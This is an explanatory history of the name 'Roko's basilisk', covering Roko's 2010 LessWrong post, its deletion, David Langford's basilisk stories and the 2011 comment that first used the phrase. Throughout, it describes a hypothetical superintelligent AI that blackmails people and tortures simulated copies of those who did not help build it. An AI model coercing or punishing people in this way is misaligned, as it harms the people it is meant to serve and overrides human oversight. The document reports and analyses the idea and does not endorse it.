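# Who named "Roko's basilisk"? The origin of the name and RationalWiki's part in it

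## What did Roko post, and why is the record of it incomplete?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did too little to help create it. It comes from a post by a user called Roko on the blog LessWrong on 23 July 2010. The name joins his username to the basilisk, a creature of European legend that kills with a look. Roko did not use that name in the post. Some people credit it to RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, but the phrase already appears in a LessWrong comment from February 2011. The post and much of the discussion about it disappeared from LessWrong, so anyone tracing the name must rely partly on copies.

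### The sites and the people

LessWrong is a community blog about rationality and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, founded it in 2009. He also worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SIAI sought donations for work on making a future superhuman AI safe. Almost any registered user could publish on LessWrong, so a post's presence there did not mean that Yudkowsky or anyone else agreed with it.

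RationalWiki is a site separate from LessWrong, written by volunteers who criticise ideas they think are unsound, including some of LessWrong's. Its article *Roko's basilisk*, in a copy from 2021, is one of two long accounts of the affair. The other is a page on LessWrong's own wiki. The two accounts differ on many points, including how seriously LessWrong's users took the argument, but they quote the central passage of the post in the same words. This suggests the quotation is accurate, though both may have relied on the same copy of the post.

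Roko is Roko Mijic, who in 2010 was a prolific and respected contributor to LessWrong and, by RationalWiki's account, an intern at SIAI. Two other people are part of the history of the name. Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu, published an essay on how to stop worrying about the argument, and RationalWiki's editors point anxious readers to it. David Gerard is a RationalWiki editor and a critic of LessWrong.

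### The argument

Roko called his post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The day before, he had written about the strain on people who think SIAI's work is the most important in the world and who feel guilty towards their families when they give it everything they can. The trick in the new post's title, which has nothing to do with punishment, was meant to relieve that strain. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Someone who buys a lottery ticket therefore wins in some branch. If the buyer has firmly resolved beforehand to donate the winnings, one version of that person becomes an enormous donor for the price of a ticket.

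The punishing AI enters as a reason for wanting such a way out. In plain steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the development of AI goes well and ends in a single, supremely powerful system that wants what is good for humanity.
2. Such an AI would have reason to wish that it had arrived sooner. RationalWiki's editors put the point in numbers: more than 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could have saved them.
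3. The AI cannot reach into the past to hurry anyone along. People in the past can try to predict its behaviour, however, and a prediction can change what they do.
4. The AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity) and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more.
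5. The threat can move only those who have thought of it, which makes them the likeliest targets. Giving more out of fear is no protection, since it shows that the threat works.

On this account, people who had ignored the subject would have a pleasant future. Roko guessed that the victims might be "the least generous half" of those already trying to reduce existential risk. RationalWiki's editors add that the AI could punish a simulation of someone long dead, which matters only to people who think that a good enough copy of themselves *is* themselves.

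The idea that an agent can influence people who lived before it depends on decision theory, and LessWrong's wiki editors explain it with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting is the choice recommended by causal decision theory, the standard view that an agent should consider only what its choice will cause. Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy of the first. Both will make the same choice, so they will get either $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" that takes account of such correlations, and it does not require the two players to be alive at the same time.

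Roko replaced the cooperation with a threat. An earlier agent, Alice, knows exactly how a later agent, Bob, reasons, so she knows that he will treat her well if she has left him a large sum of money and badly if she has not. His threat therefore affects her before he exists. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would see no point in punishing Alice for a past decision, and Alice, knowing this, could ignore him.

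Most LessWrong users who discussed the argument rejected it. They pointed out that once the AI exists, torturing people uses up resources and gains it nothing. Accepting a theory that allows cooperation across time also doesn't commit anyone to giving in to blackmail, and threatening an agent who never gives in is pointless. Yudkowsky added in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough about any such AI to be in Alice's position. Roko defended the idea in the thread. When another user thought even one in a billion was too high a probability for his AI, Roko asked why it should be so small and replied that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10⁴⁸ lives, and a billionth of that is still 10³⁹. With stakes that large, even a tiny probability gives a huge expected benefit, which is the usual objection to arguments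 of this type.

Roko did not come up with the whole idea himself, though the name "Roko's basilisk" attributes it to him alone. RationalWiki's article traces parts of it to Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor. In February 2010 Armstrong described an AI that uses simulated copies of its keeper to threaten him, and in March he wrote about blackmail under Yudkowsky's decision theory. By July people at SIAI were discussing something similar, and Roko wrote in his post that one of them had suffered "terrible nightmares" over it.

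### Coherent extrapolated volition and Roko's objection

The AI in Roko's post was designed around coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a powerful AI should aim at. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people value, and what people want now often rests on ignorance or muddle, so the AI would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and would act on that. Yudkowsky described CEV as obsolete in the year he published it, but in 2010 people on LessWrong still discussed it as the plan for a "Friendly" AI, their word for one that preserves human values. Roko wrote that punishing the ungenerous "seems to be what CEV" might do if it reasoned in the way set out above. The earliest surviving use of the name "Roko's basilisk" is hard to understand without knowing that the post was about CEV.

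Archived copies of the post and its comments suggest that Roko opposed the punishment, although many retellings have him urging people to serve the future AI. In the post he called the punishment an "ominous possibility" and said it would be unjust in an "oh-so-very utilitarian" way. In the comments he asked SIAI to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people working against existential risk. When a commenter named Gerard told him that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates than bring in money, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob.

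That commenter may have been David Gerard, who later became a RationalWiki critic of LessWrong. If so, he was present from the start, but a shared surname is weak evidence that they are the same person.

LessWrong's wiki editors take Roko's conclusion to be that nobody should ever build an AI of this kind. RationalWiki's editors, who are much less sympathetic, also grant that he wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV. But the clearest statement of this objection is in the comments, while a good deal of the post is about how a donor could escape punishment with a lottery ticket. When someone asked Roko whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure". He seems to have thought that the design was bad and that individuals had better protect themselves in the meantime. Someone who read only the famous paragraph about punishment could easily take it for a demand for money.

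### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied that he did not usually talk this way but would make an exception. "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", he wrote, then warned in capital letters against thinking about a distant blackmailer in enough detail, because only that gives it a motive to carry out its threat. He said the sensible policy was to accept bargains that benefit both sides and ignore every threat. He announced that he was banning the post, partly to spare people nightmares and partly to avoid giving any future AI a reason to follow through.

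According to RationalWiki, the post and all the comments under it were gone within four hours. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler dates Yudkowsky's reply to 24 July, so if both details are right, the four hours ran past midnight in some time zone. Yudkowsky left a notice in which he blamed the post for "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and warned that he would ban any further comments on the topic.

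Outsiders took this as proof that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He denied it on Reddit in 2014, writing that he had never thought a CEV-based AI would torture anyone, but had feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work. He also wrote that he had been shocked that someone who believed he had found a harmful thought would publish it immediately. Such a thought is also called an information hazard, meaning information that can do harm by becoming known. Yudkowsky gave this explanation four years late, when he had a reputation to repair, but his 2010 reply partly supports it. In that reply, he called the idea "a genuinely dangerous thought" but also doubted that anyone foolish enough to pursue it knew enough to come to harm.

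The ban on the topic lasted a little over five years, until October 2015. Moderators enforced it unevenly. Allusions and some discussion of press coverage got through, but moderators occasionally went back and deleted exchanges in old threads, leaving rows of "comment deleted". Two and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread for free discussion of the subject.

Roko left the site after the quarrel and deleted all his posts and comments, including those unrelated to the punishing AI. In December 2010 he returned briefly under the name "Formallyknownasroko" and wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He put the chance of harm at about one in 500. This is hard to reconcile with the view that he meant the whole thing as a provocation.

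### What survives

The record is incomplete because Yudkowsky removed the original thread, Roko removed the rest of his own writing, and the moderators kept removing other people's comments for years afterwards. The deleted discussions consisted largely of refutations, so many of the best arguments against the idea were lost.

People who disliked the deletions saved much of the material that survives. Someone kept a cached copy of the post with its comments, and others took screenshots of Yudkowsky's replies. In December 2010 one angry user, waitingforgodel, reported in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* using an automated tool to catch deleted comments, and promised a website that would display posts as they disappeared from LessWrong. The same user threatened to respond to censorship by lobbying conservatives for a law that would make a safe AI less likely. These collectors felt strongly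 about the affair and saved what they thought worth exposing, so they were unlikely to screenshot a passing remark that used a new nickname for Roko's idea.

Scholars depend on these copies too. In her 2018 article, Singler had to cite RationalWiki's copy of the post and a screenshot of Yudkowsky's answer.

Moderators deleted comments about Roko's argument, the same comments where a name for it would have appeared. The ban also gave people a reason to speak in hints, or to continue the conversation by email and in person, where it left no public trace. A search of LessWrong today can find only the oldest surviving comment that contains the phrase, and someone may have deleted an older one in the autumn of 2010. "First use" can therefore mean only the earliest surviving use, and an earlier example may yet turn up in an old saved copy of a thread.

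## Why was it called a "basilisk"?

For centuries, "basilisk" meant a monster. In the decades before Roko's post, science fiction readers also began using it for a picture that kills whoever sees it. RationalWiki's editors connect the name with this second sense through a comment a reader left under Roko's post.

### Langford's lethal pictures

The basilisk of European legend is a reptile that kills people by looking at them in some versions and by being seen in others. David Langford, the British writer behind the science fiction sense of the word, has used both versions. His short story *comp.basilisk FAQ* (revised 2006), written as a list of questions and answers, describes a creature whose gaze turns people to stone. His essay *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* calls the basilisk "death to look at" without a mirror.

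Langford published "BLIT" in the September–October 1988 issue of the magazine *Interzone*. Its main character, a terrorist called Robbo, uses a stencil to spray-paint a pattern known as the Parrot on walls in a mostly Asian neighbourhood. The pattern kills anyone who sees it clearly, so Robbo wears goggles that break up his view. The police catch him at the door of a gay pub, and four of them die when they look at his stencil. The survivors can hardly charge him with anything worse than graffiti, because no law covers attacks on the brain and nobody can examine the evidence and live. But Robbo has seen the Parrot many times in distorted fragments, and in his cell his mind starts putting them together. He begs for alcohol to blur his memory, but the police refuse, and the completed pattern kills him.

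Langford interspersed these scenes with extracts from a secret report on the images. BLIT stands for Berryman Logical Imaging Technique, named after the researcher who invented it. The word "basilisk" occurs in the story only as part of the report's security marking, even though people usually credit the story with the word's modern sense.

The idea came from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Langford told the journalist Andrew Liptak, in *Author Spotlight* (2012), that Hofstadter's favourite analogy for this was a recording that no one can play, because its vibrations destroy the record player. Langford wondered whether an image might do the same to human sight. He explains in his essay that the eye delivers a rather poor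 picture, and the brain has to do a huge amount of processing to make sense of it. A picture designed to exploit that processing might "make the brain's operating system fall over", as a malicious file crashes a computer. The victim couldn't prevent this, because the brain automatically processes what the eyes send it.

Langford himself said that these ideas came together "in a blaze of implausibility", and readers have found a gap in the reasoning. In a MetaFilter discussion of the story, under a link posted by thatwhichfalls (2005), a reader called ROU_Xenophobe argued that if the mind is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, then some input must be able to crash it. Another reader, tss, replied by describing a machine that no input can stop, because its only instruction is to read a symbol, write the same symbol back, and repeat. ROU_Xenophobe accepted the correction.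 Only some machines can be halted by an input, and nothing in Gödel's or Turing's work settles whether a brain would be one of them. Langford assumed that a fatal picture could exist for the sake of a story.

Langford returned to the idea three times. In "What Happened at Cambridge IV" (1990), a laboratory's deputy director confesses to letting the images out. After finding Berryman dead in front of his screen, he posts disks with the data to people on a security watchlist, then looks at the screen himself. *comp.basilisk FAQ*, first published in *Nature* in December 1999, is the introductory page of an imaginary online discussion group. It is set in a world where governments have banned almost all pictures from the internet. "Basilisk" is the everyday word for the images there, and Langford explains that it comes from the myth. When someone asks how a basilisk works, the short answer is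 "we mustn't say". LessWrong's users were in much the same position after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post.

The third sequel, *Different Kinds of Darkness* (2000), won a Hugo Award and can be read in Lightspeed. Its children have chips in their optic nerves that black out any place where there might be a lethal image. Some of them find a weaker image, the Trembler, which causes convulsions, and dare one another to look at it for longer and longer. When someone pins the Parrot to the school door, the caretaker sees it and dies. Jonathan, a boy who has built up to ten and a half seconds of the Trembler, also sees the Parrot but survives, and a teacher compares his practice to vaccination. In this story small doses protect people better than concealment does, which is close to what critics of LessWrong's ban argued about the deleted refutations.

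### The word before Roko's post

Other novelists soon borrowed the invention. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a character tries to scare off anyone spying on her terminal by typing that she is about to display "the Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk". This was five years before the FAQ, and Egan was already using the word "basilisk" for Langford's image. Ken MacLeod called it the "Langford visual hack" in *The Cassini Division* (1998), and his heroine complains that it is "a viral meme in its own right". People in her world keep spending resources on the slim chance that, if someone could imagine such a thing, someone could build it. They lose something by taking the idea seriously, even if no such image can exist, which is closer to what happened on LessWrong in 2010 than anything in "BLIT".

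Some readers of these books were also interested in superhuman AI. Early in 2001, someone on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people keen to transform human beings through technology, listed Langford's stories in order and quoted Egan's line, in a thread called *Most 200{0,1} prescient SciFi author?*. Yudkowsky had frequented that list in the 1990s, but he may not have read the message. By 2005, the word "basilisk" no longer referred only to one picture in one story. In that year's MetaFilter discussion, ROU_Xenophobe wrote of "Langford basilisks", mentioned "other kinds of basilisks" in Charles Stross's fiction, and suggested that someone should try an olfactory one.

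All these people still used the word for something that gets in through the senses. Their usage shows that the word was familiar in circles close to LessWrong, but not that anyone there already applied it to an *argument*. Doing so would not have been a large step, because science fiction had plenty of thoughts that destroy the thinker. In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), an alien signal starts as a lesson in symbolic logic and builds up to concepts that wipe out any mind clever enough to follow them. Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978) concerns a riddle that puts people into a coma, and nobody can isolate it from the surrounding data because recognising it is fatal.

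Langford's own usage widened to include these. In the FAQ he mentions *Macroscope* among the books that came close to predicting basilisks. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Basilisks*, signed with his initials, covers both *Macroscope* and Cherniak's riddle, and defines the theme as pure information used as a weapon against mind or body. The current version dates from 2025, so it isn't evidence of what LessWrong's users had in mind fifteen years earlier, but it does mean that Langford would now readily count a harmful argument as a basilisk.

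### The comment under Roko's post

RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* says that a LessWrong user called jimrandomh commented on the original post and noted how similar the idea was to the image in "BLIT". The article does not quote the comment or give a time or footnote for it, although it does footnote the first use of the full name. It links elsewhere to a saved copy of the thread, so its editors may well have read the comment itself. Their report is credible but second-hand.

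If the thread really was deleted within four hours, jimrandomh must have made the comparison almost immediately. It would then have been a response to the argument itself, before the deletion made the post forbidden reading. Langford was an obvious comparison because other commenters were already complaining that merely reading Roko's words had made the future AI more likely to punish them.

As RationalWiki describes it, jimrandomh compared Roko's idea to a basilisk but didn't name it. The comparison doesn't seem to have caught on immediately. According to RationalWiki's editors, people commonly spoke of "the Forbidden Post" in the following months, and the full phrase "Roko's basilisk" was first recorded in February 2011. Whoever coined the phrase could have remembered jimrandomh's comment or just read Langford or Egan.

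There is better evidence that Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, understood the word in Langford's sense. On Reddit in 2014, he explained why he had deleted the post by describing the story in which, he said, the term was coined. In his account, vandals use computer guidance to spray the image on walls for fun, hoping to erase some innocent person's mind, and decent people try to clean it off. He got some details wrong, since Robbo uses a stencil and acts out of hatred for particular groups, but the story is recognisably "BLIT". Yudkowsky compared posting the argument to painting the image on a wall, and thought it wrong whether or not the argument was any good.

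### Where the comparison fails

Langford's image kills anyone with normal sight who looks at it, whatever they believe or understand. Roko's argument could threaten only a reader who followed it, and then only if someone built the AI and it carried out the punishment. RationalWiki's editors suggest the voodoo doll as a comparison, since it harms only people who believe in it. They also mention theologians who thought that people who die without hearing of the true religion may be saved, while those who hear and reject it go to hell. The theologians' view is closer to Roko's argument than Langford's image is, because in both, knowledge harms people only by making them liable to punishment by someone else.

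A commenter in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong thread from November 2014, made the same distinction between horror stories in which a character is harmed by seeing something and those in which the harm comes from drawing a particular conclusion. The commenter took an example of the second kind from H. P. Lovecraft, and Roko's argument is also of that kind. In July 2014, Yudkowsky had likened the argument to the *Necronomicon*, Lovecraft's invented book of forbidden knowledge, to illustrate his point that nobody knew enough about such an AI to be in danger from it.

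Robbo's death makes the two cases more alike. He dies in a cell with nothing dangerous in front of him, because he can't stop his mind from filling in a pattern. Yudkowsky's warning to Roko, not to think about a distant blackmailer in too much detail, would have been good advice for Robbo too. But Robbo doesn't have to understand the Parrot for it to kill him, and nobody has to act on his thoughts.

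Roko's post itself also upset some readers, which is the only effect of it that anyone has observed. This effect was far weaker than that of Langford's basilisk. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers, 1,275 of 1,606 respondents (79.4%) said they had never felt anxious about Roko's basilisk. Another 189 (11.8%) said they had, but only because they worried about everything, and 142 (8.8%) said yes without that qualification. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not hold for LessWrong's readers in general, but they are still hard to reconcile with the claim that the idea harms everyone who encounters it.

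### The argument or the AI?

People now use "Roko's basilisk" for two things. LessWrong's wiki editors use it for the argument. They define a basilisk as any information that harms or endangers those who hear it, and say that Roko's argument got the name because hearing it was supposed to put people at risk. Yudkowsky's remark that there was no benefit in being exposed to Roko's basilisk uses the word in the same way, since people can be exposed to an idea but not to a machine that doesn't exist yet.

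Many popular accounts use "basilisk" to mean the AI. In a 2014 article for *Slate*, David Auerbach described Roko's Basilisk as a rational actor that would blackmail people if it saw that blackmail worked. RationalWiki's article first calls Roko's basilisk a thought experiment, but later discusses how much power "the hypothetical Basilisk" would have and whether it could tell that it was not living in a simulation.

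Langford's stories support the first reading. His basilisk is a pattern with no mind or wishes, and the people who do harm with it are those who create it or paint it on walls. If Roko's post is like "BLIT", the argument corresponds to the Parrot, Roko corresponds to the man with the spray can, and nothing corresponds to the AI. LessWrong users in the 2014 thread also treated a basilisk as something that a mind takes in. When they joked about a fight between a basilisk and an AI obsessed with making paperclips, a user called ThisSpaceAvailable objected that the basilisk need not be an argument. It could be a buffer overflow, an input too long for the memory set aside for it, if the AI's code failed to guard against one.

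Someone who has never heard of Langford will naturally take the basilisk to be the AI, because the mythical creature is also an agent. It kills by looking at people, much as the AI picks out its victims from the future. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* mentions both the creature, whose eyes are fatal to look into, and "BLIT", which it credits with popularising the science fiction version. Singler lists "BLIT" among the references of *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, although her subject is what the thought experiment owes to religious argument.

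The musician Grimes used the name for the AI's victim, rather than for the argument or the AI. The video for her 2015 song "Flesh Without Blood" includes a character called Roccoco Basilisk, whom the AI will torture for ever.

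## Who first wrote "Roko's basilisk"?

The earliest surviving use of the full name is in a LessWrong comment of 13 February 2011 by a user called cousin_it. That was almost seven months after Roko's post, and people on the site had already been calling his idea "the basilisk" for about two months. RationalWiki's editors also credit cousin_it, though some people believe the name came from RationalWiki.

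### The claim that RationalWiki coined it

It is hard to find anyone who has argued under their own name that RationalWiki coined the phrase, so the claim is best treated as an unattributed belief. Yudkowsky would be an obvious source because he disliked the name. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he tried to replace it with "the Babyfucker" in his Reddit thread about the idea. RationalWiki's editors mocked him for renaming something that already had an accepted name. But his objection doesn't show who he thought invented the name, and when he explained the word "basilisk" in 2014, he traced it to Langford's story.

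LessWrong's own accounts make a different complaint about RationalWiki. *Roko's basilisk*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, says that sites like RationalWiki spread the assumption that Yudkowsky had banned the topic because LessWrong's users accepted the argument. When that page appeared in October 2015, Rob Bensinger published *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* on LessWrong, and his first point was that users had generally not accepted it. Both titles use the name, which would be a little odd if LessWrong's defenders thought their critics had made it up. By 2015, though, they may have had no choice, because readers would look for that name.

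The belief may come from where people first saw the phrase. RationalWiki's editors say that theirs was for a time almost the only site discussing the idea. Someone who learned the name there, and found the LessWrong discussions deleted, could reasonably have assumed that RationalWiki had invented it.

### What people called it before

RationalWiki's editors write that "the Forbidden Post" was the usual name at first, and surviving comments on LessWrong support this. One critic of the deletion, apparently David Gerard, wrote of "the forbidden post" in an argument with Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong regular who defended Yudkowsky's decision. He also called its content "the Very Bad Idea". The exchange seems to date from December 2010, when Roko was briefly back on the site. In it, Yudkowsky conceded that he had botched the censorship and should have asked Roko privately to remove the post, and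 Roko replied that he would have done so.

If the critic was Gerard, then a future RationalWiki editor was still using other names for the idea about five months after Roko's post. This is weak evidence against the theory that RationalWiki's editors already had their own name for it, although people often use several names for the same thing.

Other users referred to the post more plainly. In September 2010 waitingforgodel, who later tracked the deletions, called it "the article". In December 2010, part of the LessWrong thread *Best career models for doing research?* turned into a quarrel about the ban, and a user whose comment had disappeared admitted that they might have said too much in it about "the Roko post".

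These names refer to a piece of writing. "The Forbidden Post" also refers to the ban, but doesn't describe what the post contained. People who wanted to discuss the idea itself needed another word, and by December 2010 many of them were using "basilisk".

On 11 December, by RationalWiki's dating, a user called Bongo suggested that LessWrong publish a policy on censorship. Bongo drafted one to tell newcomers that the moderators had banned a single topic because they considered it "a Basilisk". People who replied wrote of "the basilisk" as if everyone knew which one they meant. Some also distinguished it from a "pseudo-basilisk", an idea that upsets certain readers without putting them in real danger.

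In another exchange from around the same time, a user tried to judge how dangerous the idea was from other people's reactions. The user wrote that Yudkowsky "stares at basilisk, turns to stone", meaning that he had thought about the idea and decided to censor it. The user counted Roko and Nesov as turned to stone too, but said that another user, Vaniver, had looked and come to no harm. The user raised their estimate of the danger for each reader who turned to stone and lowered it for each who didn't. They said they preferred not to read the argument, but they could still discuss it at length, because they could use the word "basilisk" to convey that the idea was supposed to be harmful without revealing what it was. That was useful on a site where a fuller description might be deleted.

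People were also naming things after Roko. A user replying to Bongo proposed "Roko's Rule", which holds that at least once a quarter someone will recommend hiding the Basilisk and so introduce it to a new generation of readers. Less than a day later someone, probably the same user, announced another application of the rule and linked to a blog post dated 14 December 2010. This dates the rule to the middle of December, unless the blog post was already old by then.

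Two months before cousin_it's comment, LessWrong's users were writing "the basilisk", "the Roko post" and "Roko's Rule", but not yet "Roko's basilisk".

### The comment of 13 February 2011

Luke Muehlhauser was planning a book on ethics and superhuman AI, and posted the opening on LessWrong as *BOOK DRAFT* (2011). He argued that an AI able to keep improving itself might control everyone's future, so people had to choose its goals well. He planned to describe CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for those goals, in the fourth chapter and raise objections to it in the fifth.

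Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case in which CEV would fail, and for a better procedure. Muehlhauser replied that the chapter would describe the failures, but that a better procedure was beyond the scope of the book. Yudkowsky then asked for "one quick sentence" on a concrete failure.

At 23:08 UTC, cousin_it answered Yudkowsky: "Roko's basilisk is a failure mode of CEV." A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong. Roko had made much the same objection in the comments on his own post. cousin_it said he was confused that Yudkowsky needed to ask, and that he knew of no work by Yudkowsky or anyone else at SIAI that dealt with the problem, let alone any that ruled out flaws nobody had yet thought of.

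Yudkowsky answered on 14 February that "Roko's original proposed basilisk is not and never was the problem in Roko's post." He did not expect it to be part of CEV and thought general safeguards would catch it if it were. One of these was a "Last Jury", which another user took to be a panel that would decide by majority vote whether the AI should go ahead. Another was a separate calculation of what the project's donors would want, which could veto the whole plan. The donors would have had a strong reason to want a veto, since they were the AI's supposed victims.

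Most of the later replies were about the safeguards. One user objected that Yudkowsky could attach the same safeguards to any other AI, which would make the safeguards, not CEV, the valuable part of his work. Nesov answered that a safeguard can only switch off a bad design, and that the design itself must still have some chance of turning out well. A user called wedrifid supported safeguards but did not see how they made CEV better than the alternatives, which could have them too.

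Alexander Kruel quoted cousin_it's sentence at 11:13 on 14 February and asked what "failure" meant in it. cousin_it might have meant that he, as he was then, disliked the outcome, or that the AI would have miscalculated what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The difference matters because if a correct calculation still led to punishment, CEV would have worked as Yudkowsky designed it.

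Another user, apparently wedrifid, objected to the name as unfair to Roko. Roko "did not originally propose a basilisk at all", this user wrote, but only a new solution to an obscure problem in game theory. The objection has some merit, since much of the post was about how to escape the punishment, but it came too late to affect the name.

### What the phrase meant in February

In the December discussions, "the basilisk" meant the argument. cousin_it's sentence fits that meaning less well, because a failure mode of an AI could be its decision to punish people but not an argument on a blog. Yudkowsky also seems to have taken the phrase to mean the punishment, since that is presumably what he did not expect to find in CEV. Kruel likewise discussed it as an outcome.

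In its earliest surviving use, the name "Roko's basilisk" had already begun to shift from meaning the argument to meaning the AI in the argument. Journalists who later used the name for the AI itself took this shift further.

This also helps make sense of Yudkowsky's reply, in which he separated the basilisk that Roko had proposed from "the problem in Roko's post" without saying what the problem was. The reply fits his explanation, more than three years later, that he had been worried about some other version of the idea. Yudkowsky, the first person known to have answered someone who used the name, therefore thought that it referred to the wrong thing.

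### Could cousin_it have added the name later?

LessWrong users could edit their comments, and several in this thread did. Yudkowsky added a line endorsing Nesov's answers, Kruel rewrote a question he had worded badly, and another user mentioned deleting a sentence. In principle, cousin_it could have written something else in February 2011 and inserted "Roko's basilisk" years later.

The replies make it very unlikely that cousin_it added the phrase in a later edit. Kruel copied the sentence about twelve hours after cousin_it posted it, and Yudkowsky's answer makes sense only if he had just read about a basilisk of Roko's. If cousin_it had added the phrase after those replies, both of them would have had to change their comments to match. He could have edited the comment before Kruel quoted it, but that would move the date by half a day at most.

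### Was the name already in use?

cousin_it did not explain what he meant by "Roko's basilisk", and he did not put the phrase in quotation marks or say that he was making it up. The inventor of "Roko's Rule" had stated the rule in full. This could mean that people were already using "Roko's basilisk", perhaps in conversation or in comments that the moderators later deleted. It could also mean that the phrase was so easy to understand that it needed no introduction.

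No one in the thread asked what the phrase meant, though one reader did ask whether anyone had written up the Last Jury, which was not in the manuscript he had. This suggests that readers recognised the phrase, but anyone who didn't might have guessed that it concerned the banned topic and decided not to ask.

The December comments make the second explanation more likely. Anyone who had followed those discussions knew that "the basilisk" was Roko's idea, and would have understood "Roko's basilisk" the first time they saw it. Yudkowsky also added two words between "Roko's" and "basilisk" when he repeated the phrase. People don't usually do that to an established title, so he probably read it as an ordinary description of the basilisk Roko had proposed.

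If cousin_it meant the phrase only as a description, he may not have thought he was naming anything. Several people could also have come up with it independently, since "basilisk" was already in use and they only had to add Roko's name. An earlier example therefore quite likely existed, even if no one can find it now.

### RationalWiki's credit to cousin_it

In the "Naming" section of a March 2021 copy of RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the editors write that cousin_it first used the full name in early 2011. Their footnote cites his comment under Muehlhauser's draft and dates it 13 February.

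This counts against the belief that RationalWiki coined the name. The editors had no obvious reason to credit a user of a site they criticise, and they were better placed than most people to know whether one of them had used the phrase earlier. But they may not have checked, and the article does not say how they settled on cousin_it. Given the deletions, "first called" is somewhat too strong, and "first known to have been called" would be safer.

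Few other accounts mention cousin_it. LessWrong's wiki editors explain why people called the argument a basilisk, but not who first called it that. As of November 2026, a reader who looks up the name in a general online encyclopedia will probably learn that it combines Roko's username with the name of a mythical creature, but not who combined them.

### What would change the answer

The most important place to look is the edit history of RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. RationalWiki's editors say they mentioned the basilisk in that article before giving it one of its own. A wiki normally records the time and author of every change, so an old version containing "Roko's basilisk" could be dated to the minute. If it was older than 23:08 UTC on 13 February 2011, RationalWiki would have the earliest surviving use, and there would be real evidence for the first time that it coined the name.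 Even then, the editor might have copied the phrase from a LessWrong comment that no longer exists. An early remark on a RationalWiki discussion page would raise the same possibility.

Kruel may also have been the first to write the phrase. He was discussing it within hours of its first known appearance, and he later wrote about the argument at length. If a blog post or comment turned up in which he used the phrase before 13 February, he would get the credit.

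An earlier example is most likely to turn up on LessWrong, in the long threads of December 2010 or in someone's saved copy of a deleted thread, because people there were already using both halves of the name. If one is found there, cousin_it would no longer be the first person known to have written the name, but it would still have come from LessWrong.

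## What did RationalWiki and Alexander Kruel do for the name?

In February 2011, the phrase "Roko's basilisk" appeared in only one surviving LessWrong comment, and the site's moderators were still deleting discussion of the idea. By the end of 2014, the phrase had appeared in *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd*. RationalWiki probably did more than any other site to spread it. Its editors used the phrase as the title of an article, and for several years outsiders learned about the affair mainly from RationalWiki. Alexander Kruel, who had quoted cousin_it's comment within hours, also kept the name in use, though there is less evidence of his influence.

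### RationalWiki's first mention and its separate article

RationalWiki's account of Roko's idea began as a few sentences in its article on LessWrong. David Gerard had built that article, according to a hostile history of his online life that the writer tracingwoodgrains published in 2024. Someone else added the passage about Roko's idea. LessWrong's wiki editors attribute it to an anonymous editor and date it to "a few months" after Yudkowsky deleted the post, which probably means late 2010.

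The anonymous editor wrote of "a idea so horrible, so utterly Cuthulian" that LessWrong had to censor it to keep people sane. ("Cuthulian" is a misspelt reference to Cthulhu, one of Lovecraft's monsters.) As LessWrong's wiki editors quote it, the passage contains neither Roko's name nor the word "basilisk". An editor who knew the idea by that name would probably have used it, so this is evidence against RationalWiki having coined the phrase. Another editor could still have added the name before cousin_it's comment of 13 February 2011.

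RationalWiki's editors later wrote a separate article, *Roko's basilisk*. They say they wrote it because distressed LessWrong readers, who could not discuss the idea on their own site, had begun emailing them for help.

The article existed by early 2013 and may be somewhat older. The best available evidence for its date is tracingwoodgrains's report that Gerard was editing and re-editing it "from early 2013 onwards". RationalWiki's editors, citing Google Trends, say that searches for the name took off only by late 2012. If the article was new in early 2013, it did not create the initial interest in the name, because people were already searching for it.

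A long section of the article is for frightened readers. It lists what would have to be true for the threat to work, including that a human mind can model a superintelligence and that the AI can reconstruct a close copy of someone long dead. Each added condition makes the story more gripping but less probable. The section also points out that an AI that punishes people for obeying the first AI is just as easy to imagine, and that nobody has to follow a decision theory that gives terrible results. It suggests talking to a therapist, since therapists at universities in particular have probably seen this kind of anxiety before.

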